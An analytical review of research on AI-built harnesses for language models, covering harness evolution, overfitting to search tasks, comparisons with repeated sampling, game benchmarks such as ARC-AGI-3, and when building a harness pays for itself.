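Builders wrote better harnesses when they reasoned for longer. Opus 4.7's harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71.1% at low reasoning effort, 79.3% at medium, 80.7% at high and 85.6% at extra-high. The order was the same in both coding tools that Opus used. With six harnesses per level, the difference between the top two levels is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.013). The choice of coding tool mattered much less. Moving a builder from Cursor, a neutral tool, to the tool made by its own developer added an average of 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

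The harnesses also grew, from around 600 lines of code at low effort to more than 1,100 at extra-high. Length correlated only weakly with score, at about 0.22. *Doc2Harness*, in which models wrote 57 harnesses for coding agents, found a correlation of 0.61 between length and pass rate. But 96% of the variation in length among those harnesses was between models, so the correlation may only reflect that stronger builders write longer code.

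The number of validation rounds a builder ran, 4.9 on average, correlated only weakly with the final score (0.17). The longest search for a GPT-5.4-mini harness, 15 rounds by GPT-5.5, produced one that scored 83.7%, below that builder's average. Testing was still useful, since the validation score rose by an average of 21.6 points between a builder's first recorded round and its best one. Builders also had a reason to stop early, because their instructions counted every round against them. Struggling builders may have tested more, which would hide some of the benefit. In Evo-Bench, two builders did improve with more rounds, but a long agentic task can fail in ways that are harder to foresee than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

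### Moving the reasoning into code

For 18 of the harnesses, Qian and colleagues could tell whether each answer came from code or the target. Harnesses that answered a larger share of questions in code tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). GPT-5.5 built five of the six harnesses with the highest shares, so the correlation could again reflect the quality of the builder. But the pattern also appears among five harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. The three that answered 48% to 75% of the questions in code scored between 70% and 76%, while the two that answered 31% and 39% scored about 61%.

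Answering questions in code helps only if the code is correct. One harness built by Codex-5.3 answered 58% of the questions in code and scored 66.7%, while one built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46% in code and scored 87.0%. This may be why having a deterministic solver adds only 2.6 points in the comparison of techniques.

How much a builder can move into code depends on the questions. On average, code answered 94% of BigToM, 51% of Hi-ToM, 44% of MMToM-QA and 36% of MuMA-ToM. Hi-ToM suits code because He and colleagues used a script to generate its stories and answers. In one story, Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase, and Charlotte then leaves the room. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves too. Charlotte still thinks the pear is in the suitcase, and a program can work this out by recording where each person last saw it. Aiden then announces that the pear is in a blue drawer.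 Under the stories' rules, people believe a speaker who left the room after they did, so Charlotte now thinks the pear is in the drawer. Isabella, who left after Aiden, does not believe him. A builder that writes these rules into its harness is largely recreating the script that produced the answers.

The builders did this imperfectly. The eight strongest harnesses correctly answered nearly every question about where the object really was, but only 70% of those that required following four layers of belief.

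### Was any ability transferred?

Opus 4.7 wrote one harness whose code answered essentially all 3,900 questions, and the harness scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini, the target model, contributed almost nothing, so the score would have been about the same with any other target, or with none. Qian and colleagues call building such a harness "capability transfer" from a strong model to a weak one. That term can mislead, because here Opus solved the task by writing a program, and GPT-5.4-mini's ability to answer such questions did not change.

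Results from the human-built harness support this reading. In *UserHarness*, eight models averaged between 46% and 78% with a plain prompt across the four sets and a simpler fifth one, and between 92% and 96% in the harness. Qian, Liu and Ji then removed the model. The rules alone scored 86.4% on Hi-ToM, 91.3% on MMToM-QA and 93.7% on MuMA-ToM, and adding a 32-billion-parameter model raised those scores by only 0.7, 6.7 and 2.1 points. The researchers had refined the rules on the test questions, though without the answers, so rules written in advance might score lower.

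BigToM is the exception: the same rules scored only 6.75% there without a model. Each question has two choices, so that score is far below chance and reflects some systematic failure more than the difficulty of the questions. By contrast, 24 of the AI builders' 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini got every BigToM question right, including five of the six that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself.

A perfect score on 1,200 questions is suspicious because the stories, which GPT-4 wrote, contain flaws. Two experts checked a sample of the story templates for Gandhi and colleagues, and judged that 92% and 96% of them followed the intended structure. The harnesses with perfect scores therefore probably relied on regularities in the data. Qian, Liu and Ji barred their harness from using labels that showed which option described the old belief and which the updated one. Such labels would have made a perfect score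 easy if the builders' files contained them, but code that recognised the stories' stock phrases might also have achieved one.

Qian and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because finding structure in a small sample is part of what they want to measure. That is reasonable for a test of builders, but the result is weak evidence of how much a harness can help a weaker model reason. BigToM supplied about 11 of the 27.5 points of average uplift, but the overall result doesn't depend on it. The average gain on the other three sets was 22 points, and the target answered more of those questions itself.

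### Code that plays

Code can also handle some parts of agentic tasks better than a model. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoHarness* that 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write a function to check whether moves are legal in each of 145 text games. When a proposed move fails the check, the harness sends it back to the model with a warning and asks for another. The model revised each function after each batch of errors, 14.5 times on average. In fresh test games, every move was legal.

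This left the choice of move to the model. In 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 single-player games, its average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Lou and colleagues then had Gemini-2.5-Flash write programs that play the single-player games without any model. These averaged 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. The lead is small, and GPT-5.2 did better in five games and worse in three. As with the Opus harness, this left no target model to help. The researchers did not try this on two-player games, where a program would have to account for its opponent.

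Most practical work can probably be divided this way only in part. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) describes a harness that converts legislation into a structured file format. Code splits the pages, fills in templates and checks that the file is valid. The target model does only the work that requires interpreting the text, but its ability still matters for that work.

### Room for improvement

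A harness can only correct the target's mistakes, so a target that already does well has less to gain. With the same builders, Gemini-3.5-flash gained less than half as much as GPT-5.4-mini. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where its plain-prompt score of 49% was no better than guessing. It gained 9 points on MMToM-QA, but lost 4 on Hi-ToM and 2 on MuMA-ToM, where it had scored 98% without help. Gemini did worse with the harness than without it in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and question set, while GPT-5.4-mini never did worse in the matching comparison.

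Builders adapted to the stronger target, leaving MuMA-ToM entirely to the model in 73% of the harnesses for Gemini, compared with 40% of those for GPT-5.4-mini. A simple safeguard would be to use the plain prompt for any question type where it scores higher than the built harness in validation.

Qian and colleagues go further and propose a "headroom law". They define headroom as 1 minus the target's score without a harness, and find a correlation of 0.75 between headroom and uplift. But the starting score is part of both quantities, so they would be correlated even if it had no bearing on the final score. Let *B* be the starting score and *F* the final score, and suppose the two are unrelated and equally variable. Then:

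corr(1 − *B*, *F* − *B*) = Var(*B*) ÷ √(Var(*B*) × 2Var(*B*)) = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71

Medical researchers have argued over the same problem in studies of whether patients with worse strokes recover more. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that when first and last scores are unrelated, the correlation should be compared with 0.71, not zero (−0.71 in these studies, because they use the starting score itself). A correlation of 0.75 is barely higher, and it comes from only eight starting scores, one for each target on each question set.

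The gap between the two targets narrowed from 27 points with a plain prompt to 12 points with built harnesses, which is better evidence that weak targets gain more. The scores of the eight models in *UserHarness* converged even more. But some of this convergence occurs because targets get the same score wherever the same code produces the answer in place of the model.

On agentic tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether harnesses help less as models get stronger. In machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that a specialised harness helped weaker models, while stronger models did as well or better with a plain harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five harnesses with small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. One harness's lead over the best alternative shrank from 46 points at the smallest size to 7 at the largest,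 because the alternatives worked better with larger models. The gap between the best and worst harness showed no clear trend, so the apparent benefit of a harness depended on which other harness it was compared with.

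## Does a better harness beat giving the same model more attempts?

Even if a built harness beats a plain one, building it may not have been the best use of the computation. To find a better harness, a builder may have the target model attempt the same tasks dozens of times. The user could instead spend those attempts on the tasks that need doing and keep the best answer to each.

### How harness evolution works

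Two systems from spring 2026 established the basic method of harness evolution, in which a builder repeatedly tests a harness, studies the failures and revises it. Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness gives the builder, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a folder with the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. Testing one harness can produce ten million tokens of records, so the builder searches the folder with standard command-line tools and reads only what it needs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it opened a median of 82 files per round, about half of them code and half run records. It can rewrite any part of the harness. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and chooses among them by their scores on the tasks used during the search.

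Progress can be slow. In the terminal search, the first six revisions all scored below the starting harness. The builder traced the first two failures to a new prompt about cleaning up, used in both revisions, which had led the target to delete files it still needed. After four more revisions failed, the builder left the existing rules alone and added a command that runs before the target starts work. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and the available memory, which saves the target two to four turns of exploring. This took about 80 lines of code and improved results on 7 of the 89 tasks.

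Lee and colleagues also tested the resulting harness with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the builder. Haiku passed 37.6% of the tasks with it, compared with 33.7% with Terminus-KIRA, the human-built harness that the builder had extended, and 35.5% with Goose, the best human-built harness reported for Haiku. The lead over Goose is about two tasks.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* describes AHE, a system that tracks each change more closely. It divides the harness into seven kinds of file, including the system prompt, tools, middleware and long-term memory. After each round, one agent reads the run records and reports why each task passed or failed. The builder then edits the files and notes which failures each edit should fix and which passes it might break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system undoes edits that did not work. At the end, it keeps the version with the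 highest pass@1.

About a third of the builder's predicted fixes came true, five times the rate expected by chance. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, so it still needed the full retest each round.

GPT-5.4 filled every role in AHE, including that of the target model. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% with only a shell tool to 77.0% after ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. The same model scored 71.9% with OpenAI's Codex harness.

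### The objection

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, objected to how researchers measure such gains. These searches use many scored attempts. AHE ran each of the 89 tasks at least twice in each of ten rounds, for at least 1,780 runs in all. Neither team had checked how well the target would do on the same tasks with more attempts in an unchanged harness. Both teams also reported terminal scores on the same tasks they had used in the search.

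Wang and colleagues compared four procedures, each with a budget of five runs per task, to separate the effect of a better harness from the effect of more attempts. The server-log example, in which the target tends to finish without running its script, can illustrate how each procedure works.

In **parallel sampling**, the target might run the script in two of its five separate attempts, see the error and correct the folder name. If no tests are available, the model looks at all five results and picks one, perhaps wrongly. If tests are available, the procedure returns any attempt that passes.

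In **sequential refinement**, each attempt passes a summary to the next. The first summary might include the fact that the script never ran, so the second attempt runs it. Without tests, the fifth attempt is the answer, even if an earlier one was better. With tests, each summary includes the test result, and the task counts as solved if any attempt passes.

**Harness evolution** revises one harness using many tasks, including the log task. The target attempts every task once in the starting harness, and the builder looks for common failures. For example, it might find that many scripts never ran and add a rule that runs them. The target then attempts every task again in the revised harness, and the process repeats until the target has used five versions. The final harness is the version in which the target passed the most tasks, or the last version if no tests are available. The answer to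 the log task comes from one run in that harness.

**Harness scaling** revises the harness for the log task alone. After the first failure, the builder might write the correct folder name into the prompt, which would solve this task but not help with any other. The target makes five attempts, and the builder revises the harness before each new one. The answer is the last attempt or, if tests are available, any attempt that passes them.

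### Results on terminal tasks

The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Wang and colleagues started from a harness with only a shell tool and ran everything twice.

| Procedure | No tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
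| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution with all three models. The average gap of about five points comes mostly from GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% with the starting harness to 69.7% with the evolved one. The gaps for the other two models were 3.3 and 1.6 points, which could be luck. Harness scaling came within half a point of parallel sampling, so revising a harness could still help. The hard part was finding one revision that helped across all the tasks when the builder couldn't reliably tell which runs had succeeded.

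Most of parallel sampling's apparent 12-point lead over the evolved harness with tests (82.0% to 69.7%) comes from using the tests to select the answer. Parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. The evolved harness gets a single attempt, with no selection. If a target model passes 30% of the time on each attempt, a new harness would have to raise that rate to 83% to match five attempts with a test to select among them.

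Like-for-like comparisons give much smaller differences. With one attempt per task, the evolved harness scored 2.1 points above the starting harness. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, harness evolution scored 3 points below parallel sampling, a gap of fewer than three tasks.

Whether it is fair to use the tests depends on the work. A programmer whose project already has a good test suite can run five fixes through it and keep one that passes. Someone who wants to count the errors in a log probably has no test and has to rely on the model to choose an answer. When the model chose, five attempts added only about 4 points to the score, compared with 14 when the tests were used to choose.

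Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten runs per task only with Opus 4.6. Without tests, harness evolution still scored lower than parallel sampling, at 71.9% against 73.6%. With tests, the evolved harness scored 73.6% on a single attempt, 5.1 points above the starting harness, but it was evaluated on the same tasks it had evolved on.

### Does the evolved harness work on new tasks?

The gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept the search and test tasks separate. On the 34 held-out tasks, the starting and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%. The evolved harness raised Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4. With the larger budget, Opus's score fell by 0.3 points.

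They conclude that the builder had learned shortcuts for particular tasks. Their examples are convincing, but they come from harness scaling, where fitting a single task is the goal. One revision records which version of a proof assistant to install, and another explains how to count the tokens in one dataset. The edits they describe from harness evolution are more general, such as warnings about the remaining budget and a check that the required files exist before the target finishes. These sound useful for new tasks, so overfitting may not be the full explanation.

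Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that there was little room for improvement. On version 2.1 of the benchmark, which repairs 28 faulty tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 75% with only a shell, close to the 77.0% that AHE reached on the older version after ten rounds. The model may be unable to solve many of the remaining tasks in any harness. The same researchers found large gains from revising the harness in unfamiliar games, where there was much more room for improvement.

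The test was also too small to rule out a modest gain. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs, it had 204 pairs of runs to compare. If the outcome differs in about 15% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15/204), or 2.7 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of three or four points. The search was also smaller than the original AHE search, with five rounds instead of ten and one run per task in each round instead of at least two. Wang and colleagues switched off an agent that looks for ideas in outside sources, and they did not test Meta-Harness.

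### A harness that does transfer

A month later, *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addressed overfitting. Its system forbids edits that name a particular task, test or file, and tells the builder to check whether each edit would still help with an unseen software library. It also asks the target what hindered it, once before it shows the target the pass or fail result and once after. The builder may use only complaints that the run records support. The system revises the code and the written guidance separately, then merges the useful changes.

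Zhang and colleagues evolved a harness on 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450:

| Harness for GPT-5.4 | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The 8.8-point gain on unseen tasks is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks, and it is much better evidence than the 12-point gain on the search tasks. Most of the gain seems to come from the ban on specific edits, which alone raised the score on unseen tasks to 58.4%. Adding the target's negative feedback raised the search score from 62% to 66% but lowered the score on unseen tasks to 55.8%, the kind of overfitting Wang and colleagues warned about. Merging the two sets of changes more carefully raised the score on unseen tasks to 60.4%.

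HarnessCompass made 15 passes through the search tasks, compared with 20 for AHE if both use the same number of runs per task. HarnessCompass took 5 rounds and AHE took 20, but HarnessCompass runs the tasks three times per round, once with the current harness and once with each of two revisions.

The study's larger gap is that Zhang and colleagues did not compare their harness with parallel sampling. Their results therefore answer the objection about overfitting but not the one about extra attempts. They also turned off GPT-5.4's extended reasoning to isolate the effect of the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the same model scored 75.2% on all 500 tasks with high reasoning effort and only a shell, while HarnessCompass reached 61.0%. A user with access to the reasoning setting would probably gain more by turning it on than by adding the harness, though a harness could still be useful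 for a model without that setting.

### What if the builder is stronger than the target?

In the terminal experiments by Wang and colleagues, each model revised its own harness. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, was the target, and it also summarized its failures and edited the harness. Its poor results may reflect the weakness of the builder as much as the limits of harness evolution. Zhang and colleagues also used one model for every role. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence on whether a strong builder can help a weak target.

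A finished harness can still be moved to a weaker model. In AHE, the harness that GPT-5.4 had evolved raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8% on the terminal tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. These were the same tasks it was evolved on, so some of the gain could come from what the builder had learned about them. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks were new, the harness raised GPT-5.4's own score by only 0.4 points, though it used 12% fewer tokens. HarnessCompass raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 unseen tasks, a small gain for a model that was already doing better than GPT-5.4.

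*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 use Meta-Harness to build harnesses for much weaker open-weight models, then ran each of these models up to 128 times on each held-out task. They wanted to know whether a new harness makes a model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve (elicitation) or lets it solve tasks it otherwise never would (expansion).

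If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes a success is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose a target passes a task in 16 of 128 runs. Its pass@1 is 12.5%, its pass@5 is about 49%, and its pass@128 is 100%. If a new harness raises the number of passing runs to 64, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@128 stays at 100%, so the gain would be pure elicitation.

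The results on LawBench, where the target predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, were close to this. The built harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25.1 points with one attempt but only 3.0 with 64. In 64 attempts at each of 100 cases, the original harness solved 53 at least once, and the new one solved 49 of those and 7 others. More attempts with the original harness could have found nearly all the same correct answers, but a user would benefit only if they could tell which answers were correct, which is the hard part of this task.

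Unlike LawBench, AppWorld is an agentic benchmark, in which the target writes code to operate simulated apps. There, a better harness let the target solve tasks that extra attempts alone did not. In 128 attempts at the hardest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% in the original harness and between 88.9% and 92.1% in two harnesses that Opus built. Raising the model's reasoning effort in the original harness also brought it to 92.1%.

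More attempts can fail to help if the harness never finds the information the model needs, as happened with one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched a collection of articles twice, but the second search only repeated the question, and Qwen3-8B never saw the article it needed in 128 attempts. The built harness used its second search to look for the name that the first had turned up. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. Such cases were uncommon. Across the hard questions in that set, the built harnesses solved at most 2.4 points more than the original when both had 128 attempts.

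### When does a harness pay for itself?

Because a finished harness can be reused, it may still work out cheaper than extra attempts in the long run. Suppose building costs *B*, one attempt costs *a* in the old harness and *b* in the new one, and the alternative is *k* attempts at each task. After *N* tasks, the extra attempts have cost *Nka* and the new harness has cost *B* + *Nb*. The two are equal when:

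*N* = *B* ÷ (*ka* − *b*)

If every run costs the same, and the alternative is five attempts, this is simply the number of runs used in building divided by four:

| Search | Runs of the target | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Harness evolution in Wang and colleagues' main test | 5 × 89 = 445 | about 111 |
| HarnessCompass, at one run per task | 15 × 50 = 750 | about 188 |
| AHE, at two runs per task | 20 × 89 = 1,780 | 445 |

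These figures leave out the builder's work. Wang and colleagues say that editing a harness costs very little compared with running the tasks, but that depends on the models. *MESH-Harness* reports dollar costs with Claude Opus 5 as the builder and the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, a Meta-Harness search and the final test cost $35.87 together. The test accounted for only $2.31 of that, so building the harness cost $33.56. At the same price per attempt, making five attempts instead of one would add $9.23 for each set of tasks that size. By the end of the fourth set, the extra attempts would have cost more than building the harness.

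But the harness from that search scored 53.1 on the held-out tasks, below the 55.5 of the handwritten harness the search started from, so no amount of use would recover the cost. AHE scored lower still, at 49.0. *MESH-Harness* proposes a method that recombines interchangeable parts, which reached 58.1. Building that harness cost $32.48 and testing it cost $0.93, so by the same calculation it would pay for itself during the ninth set.

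The break-even point also assumes that one attempt in the new harness succeeds as often as five in the old one. That is far from true on terminal tasks with tests. Without tests, five attempts added only about 4 points, so a harness that adds more than that on new tasks would be both better and about five times cheaper to run. HarnessCompass added 8.8 points, but on a different benchmark, where five attempts might add more or less than 4.

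Someone whose tasks keep changing may stop using a harness before it has recouped its cost. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Wang and colleagues' result and argues that, for such users, building a harness is worthwhile only if the search costs far less than testing a large population of harnesses. Cheaper searches seem possible. *Task-CoEvolve* cut the cost of searching on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 67% to 80%, with similar results, by testing each candidate on the tasks that best distinguish good harnesses from bad ones. A saving of that size would lower AHE's break-even point from 445 tasks to between 90 and 150.

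## What changes when the task is an unfamiliar game?

Wang and colleagues, whose evolved harness brought no gain on held-out terminal tasks, also tried revising harnesses for games, where they expected the revisions to matter more. A model that has never seen a game must discover the rules by playing, sometimes over hundreds of moves. The game responds to every move, so the model gets frequent evidence about which of its ideas are wrong. Starting scores were also low, which left plenty of room for improvement.

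### Puzzle games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes one such set of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or what counts as winning. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten people finished on their first encounter. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the private games.

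The score for each completed level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

If the human reference for a level is 20 moves and the model takes 40, the model scores 25% on that level. A cap limits the credit for beating the human reference. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game, a perfect first level alone is worth 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%. Thinking and running code do not count as moves.

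### A new harness for each game

Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games and allowed each set-up at most 2,000 moves per game. They started from VISTA, a human-built harness that gives the model exact images of the game and tools for inspecting them. The same model played the game and revised the harness, so these experiments do not test whether a strong model can build a harness for a weaker one.

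In the fixed version, the model could refine its strategy but not its harness. A second version restored VISTA's memory, two files where the model keeps notes. A third also let the model write tools, skills (reusable instructions), and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events).

| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Levels completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: score | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
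| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| VISTA, fixed and without memory | 43.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| VISTA with memory | 59.3 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with memory, tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 6.2 | 38.2 | 4.8 |

The levels are averages per game, out of 7.3. Full revision raised Opus's score by 79% and Terra's by 81% compared with the fixed VISTA. Opus scored higher with full revision in 19 of the 25 games, and Terra did in 18.

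Part of the gain, however, comes from restoring a memory system that VISTA's designers had already built. Scores were 31% and 47% higher when the models could also write tools, skills and hooks than when VISTA only had its memory on. The budgets also equalized only the number of moves. Opus ran its own tools about 132 times per game and Terra 197 times, and these runs did not count toward the budget, so full revision may have used considerably more computation.

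Moving from memory to full revision barely changed how many levels Terra completed. It mostly changed which levels Terra completed and how many moves they took. About 60% of the gain from this step came from two games, tr87 and m0r0, apparently from one run of each.

In tr87, the player has to match symbols. With memory alone, Terra misjudged the size of the symbols, filled its notes with failed combinations, and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. With full revision, it wrote a short program that read the symbols cell by cell and compared them under every rotation and reflection. It then cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

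In lp85, the player rotates rings of tiles until certain tiles reach their targets. Opus finished the game with both versions of the harness. On the last level, it took 133 moves with memory alone and 20 with a search program it had written for that level. The human reference is 159 moves.

### Games that a program plays

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, uses established video games. In the five tasks Wang and colleagues chose, the model writes a program that plays the game, tests it, and submits it to a judge that returns a score. The harness being revised is the one the model works in while it writes the program, not the program itself.

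Each run lasted 12 hours, including any time spent revising the harness. In the fixed-harness condition, Opus 4.8 used Claude Code and GPT-5.4 used Codex. In the other condition, each model reviewed its own harness after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first, and mostly edited the memory.

| Game | Opus 4.8, fixed | Opus 4.8, revised | GPT-5.4, fixed | GPT-5.4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
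| Wesnoth (battle tactics) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| OpenTTD (transport company) | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| NetHack | 44.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| OpenRCT2 (theme park) | 38.4 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Dungeon Crawl | 17.1 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| Average | 48.3 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

These are gains of 13.3% and 8.5%, or about 11% on average. The result for GPT-5.4 depends heavily on the theme park game. Its average gain over the other four games was only 1.4 points, and each score is an average of just two runs. GPT-5.4 also did worse with revision at first. After two hours it averaged 32.8 with revision and 41.0 without it, and the revised runs caught up only at about four hours.

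In both sets of games, Wang and colleagues compared revision only with sequential refinement, not with the parallel attempts that did best on terminal tasks without tests. The missing comparison may not matter much for the long programming tasks, because *EdgeBench* reports that continuous experience outperforms independent restarts.

### Carrying a harness to another game

A harness revised for one game can contain a lot of knowledge about that game, or even its solution. The ARC Prize Foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show why its official leaderboard ignores scores on those games. The search program for the last level of lp85 is nearly as specific. A program that compares symbols exactly could be useful in other games, but only those with similar symbols.

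The foundation also had researchers develop general harnesses on three games and then tested them on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three development games, so the harness helped on one unseen game but not the other, although the foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

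*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured transfer to unseen games over many more builds. Models wrote a harness for ARC-AGI-3 from a minimal starting point, revised it twice using results from five practice games, and played 20 others that had no influence on the revisions. Over 27 builds, the two revisions added an average of 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 on the unseen games (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). The revised harness scored higher on the unseen games in 15 builds and lower in 12. This is much less encouraging than Wang and colleagues' result, where each revision only had to help in the game being played.

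The same model again built the harness and played the game, but Lehmann and Vahdati also paired some builders with different players. Harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve the play of the weaker Terra or Luna. Terra's gains with VISTA show that it can benefit from a harness, so Sol's harnesses may have failed to help because they were suited to Sol.

### Rejecting illegal moves

A weak player can have a plan and still lose because it breaks the rules. To address this problem in the AutoHarness experiments of Lou and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote a legal-move checker for each of 145 text games. The checker has to encode the rules but not a strategy for playing well.

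Suppose the model is playing White in chess. Its king is on e1, its knight is on g1, and a black rook on e8 attacks the king along an open file. The model proposes moving the knight to f3. Before the move reaches the game, the checker works through it:

1. White has a piece on g1, and it is a knight.
2. A knight can move from g1 to f3, and no white piece is in the way on f3.
3. On a copy of the board with the knight on f3, the rook still attacks the king.
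4. The move is therefore illegal, and the function returns "false".

After a warning, the model proposes moving the knight to e2 instead, where it blocks the rook. The checker accepts the move, and the harness plays it. The checker does not assess whether blocking was the best reply.

To develop each checker, Gemini wrote two functions, one to propose a move and another to judge whether a move is legal. The system ran them in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 moves each, and stopped a run at the first illegal move. Gemini then saw up to five of the errors. If the checker had approved an illegal move, Gemini revised both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected it, Gemini revised only the proposing function. The search kept several versions and alternated between improving the most accurate ones and trying less explored ones. Chess took 64 rounds and Othello 62, while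 many simple games took one.

Gemini had a description of each game and its possible actions, but Lou and colleagues removed any list of currently legal moves so that the checker couldn't just copy it.

The finished code's perfect record in the test games apparently covers only moves that the code itself proposed. When Gemini chose the moves in 16 single-player games, the code still let some illegal moves through in seven of them, including a sliding-tile puzzle where 3.4% of moves were illegal. Gemini probably tried kinds of move that the code had never proposed during development.

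The checker helped most where Gemini had been breaking the rules most often. In a peg-jumping game, the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98%, and the average reward from 0.33 to 0.78. In Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way, legal moves rose from 82% to 97% and the reward from 0.69 to 1. These two account for about two-thirds of the net gain across the 16 games.

Only part of this harness is specific to a game. The loop that prompts the model for a move, checks it and prompts again would work in any game with clear rules, but the chess function is useless in Othello. The loop would probably help less in ARC-AGI-3, because the main difficulty is finding out what the moves do and what the goal is.

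### One harness for every environment

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests a harness whose control logic contains nothing about any particular game. The harness runs OpenAI's Codex with the same code, prompts and tools on ARC-AGI-3, a set of text mazes called AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each environment supplies its own description. Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, designed the harness, so the study shows what a general improvement can look like, but not that a model could have designed it.

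The experiment changed one instruction. The original was to continue until the task was complete. The new one told the model to continue while it was confident, but if it ran into a problem or was unsure, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". A script, rather than a person, replied to the report with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description if necessary, and the model carried on in the same conversation.

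The table gives average scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The last two columns show harnesses with control logic made for ARC-AGI-3.

| Model and reasoning effort | Original instruction | Stop and report | Stop and report, scripted resets | Full ARC-AGI-3 harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
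| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Stopping to report raised the average in all four cases, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Most of Rodionov's averages come from three runs, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on 20 of these games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points.

Scores were also higher with the new instruction in seven of eight maze comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. This is good evidence that the instruction's benefit is not specific to ARC-AGI-3, because Rodionov developed it on the ARC-AGI-3 games without using the maze results. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no clear direction.

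The new instruction also increased costs by 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 7% to 40% in the mazes. Rodionov did not compare the two instructions at equal cost, so the pauses may help because the model reconsiders its approach, or just because it thinks more.
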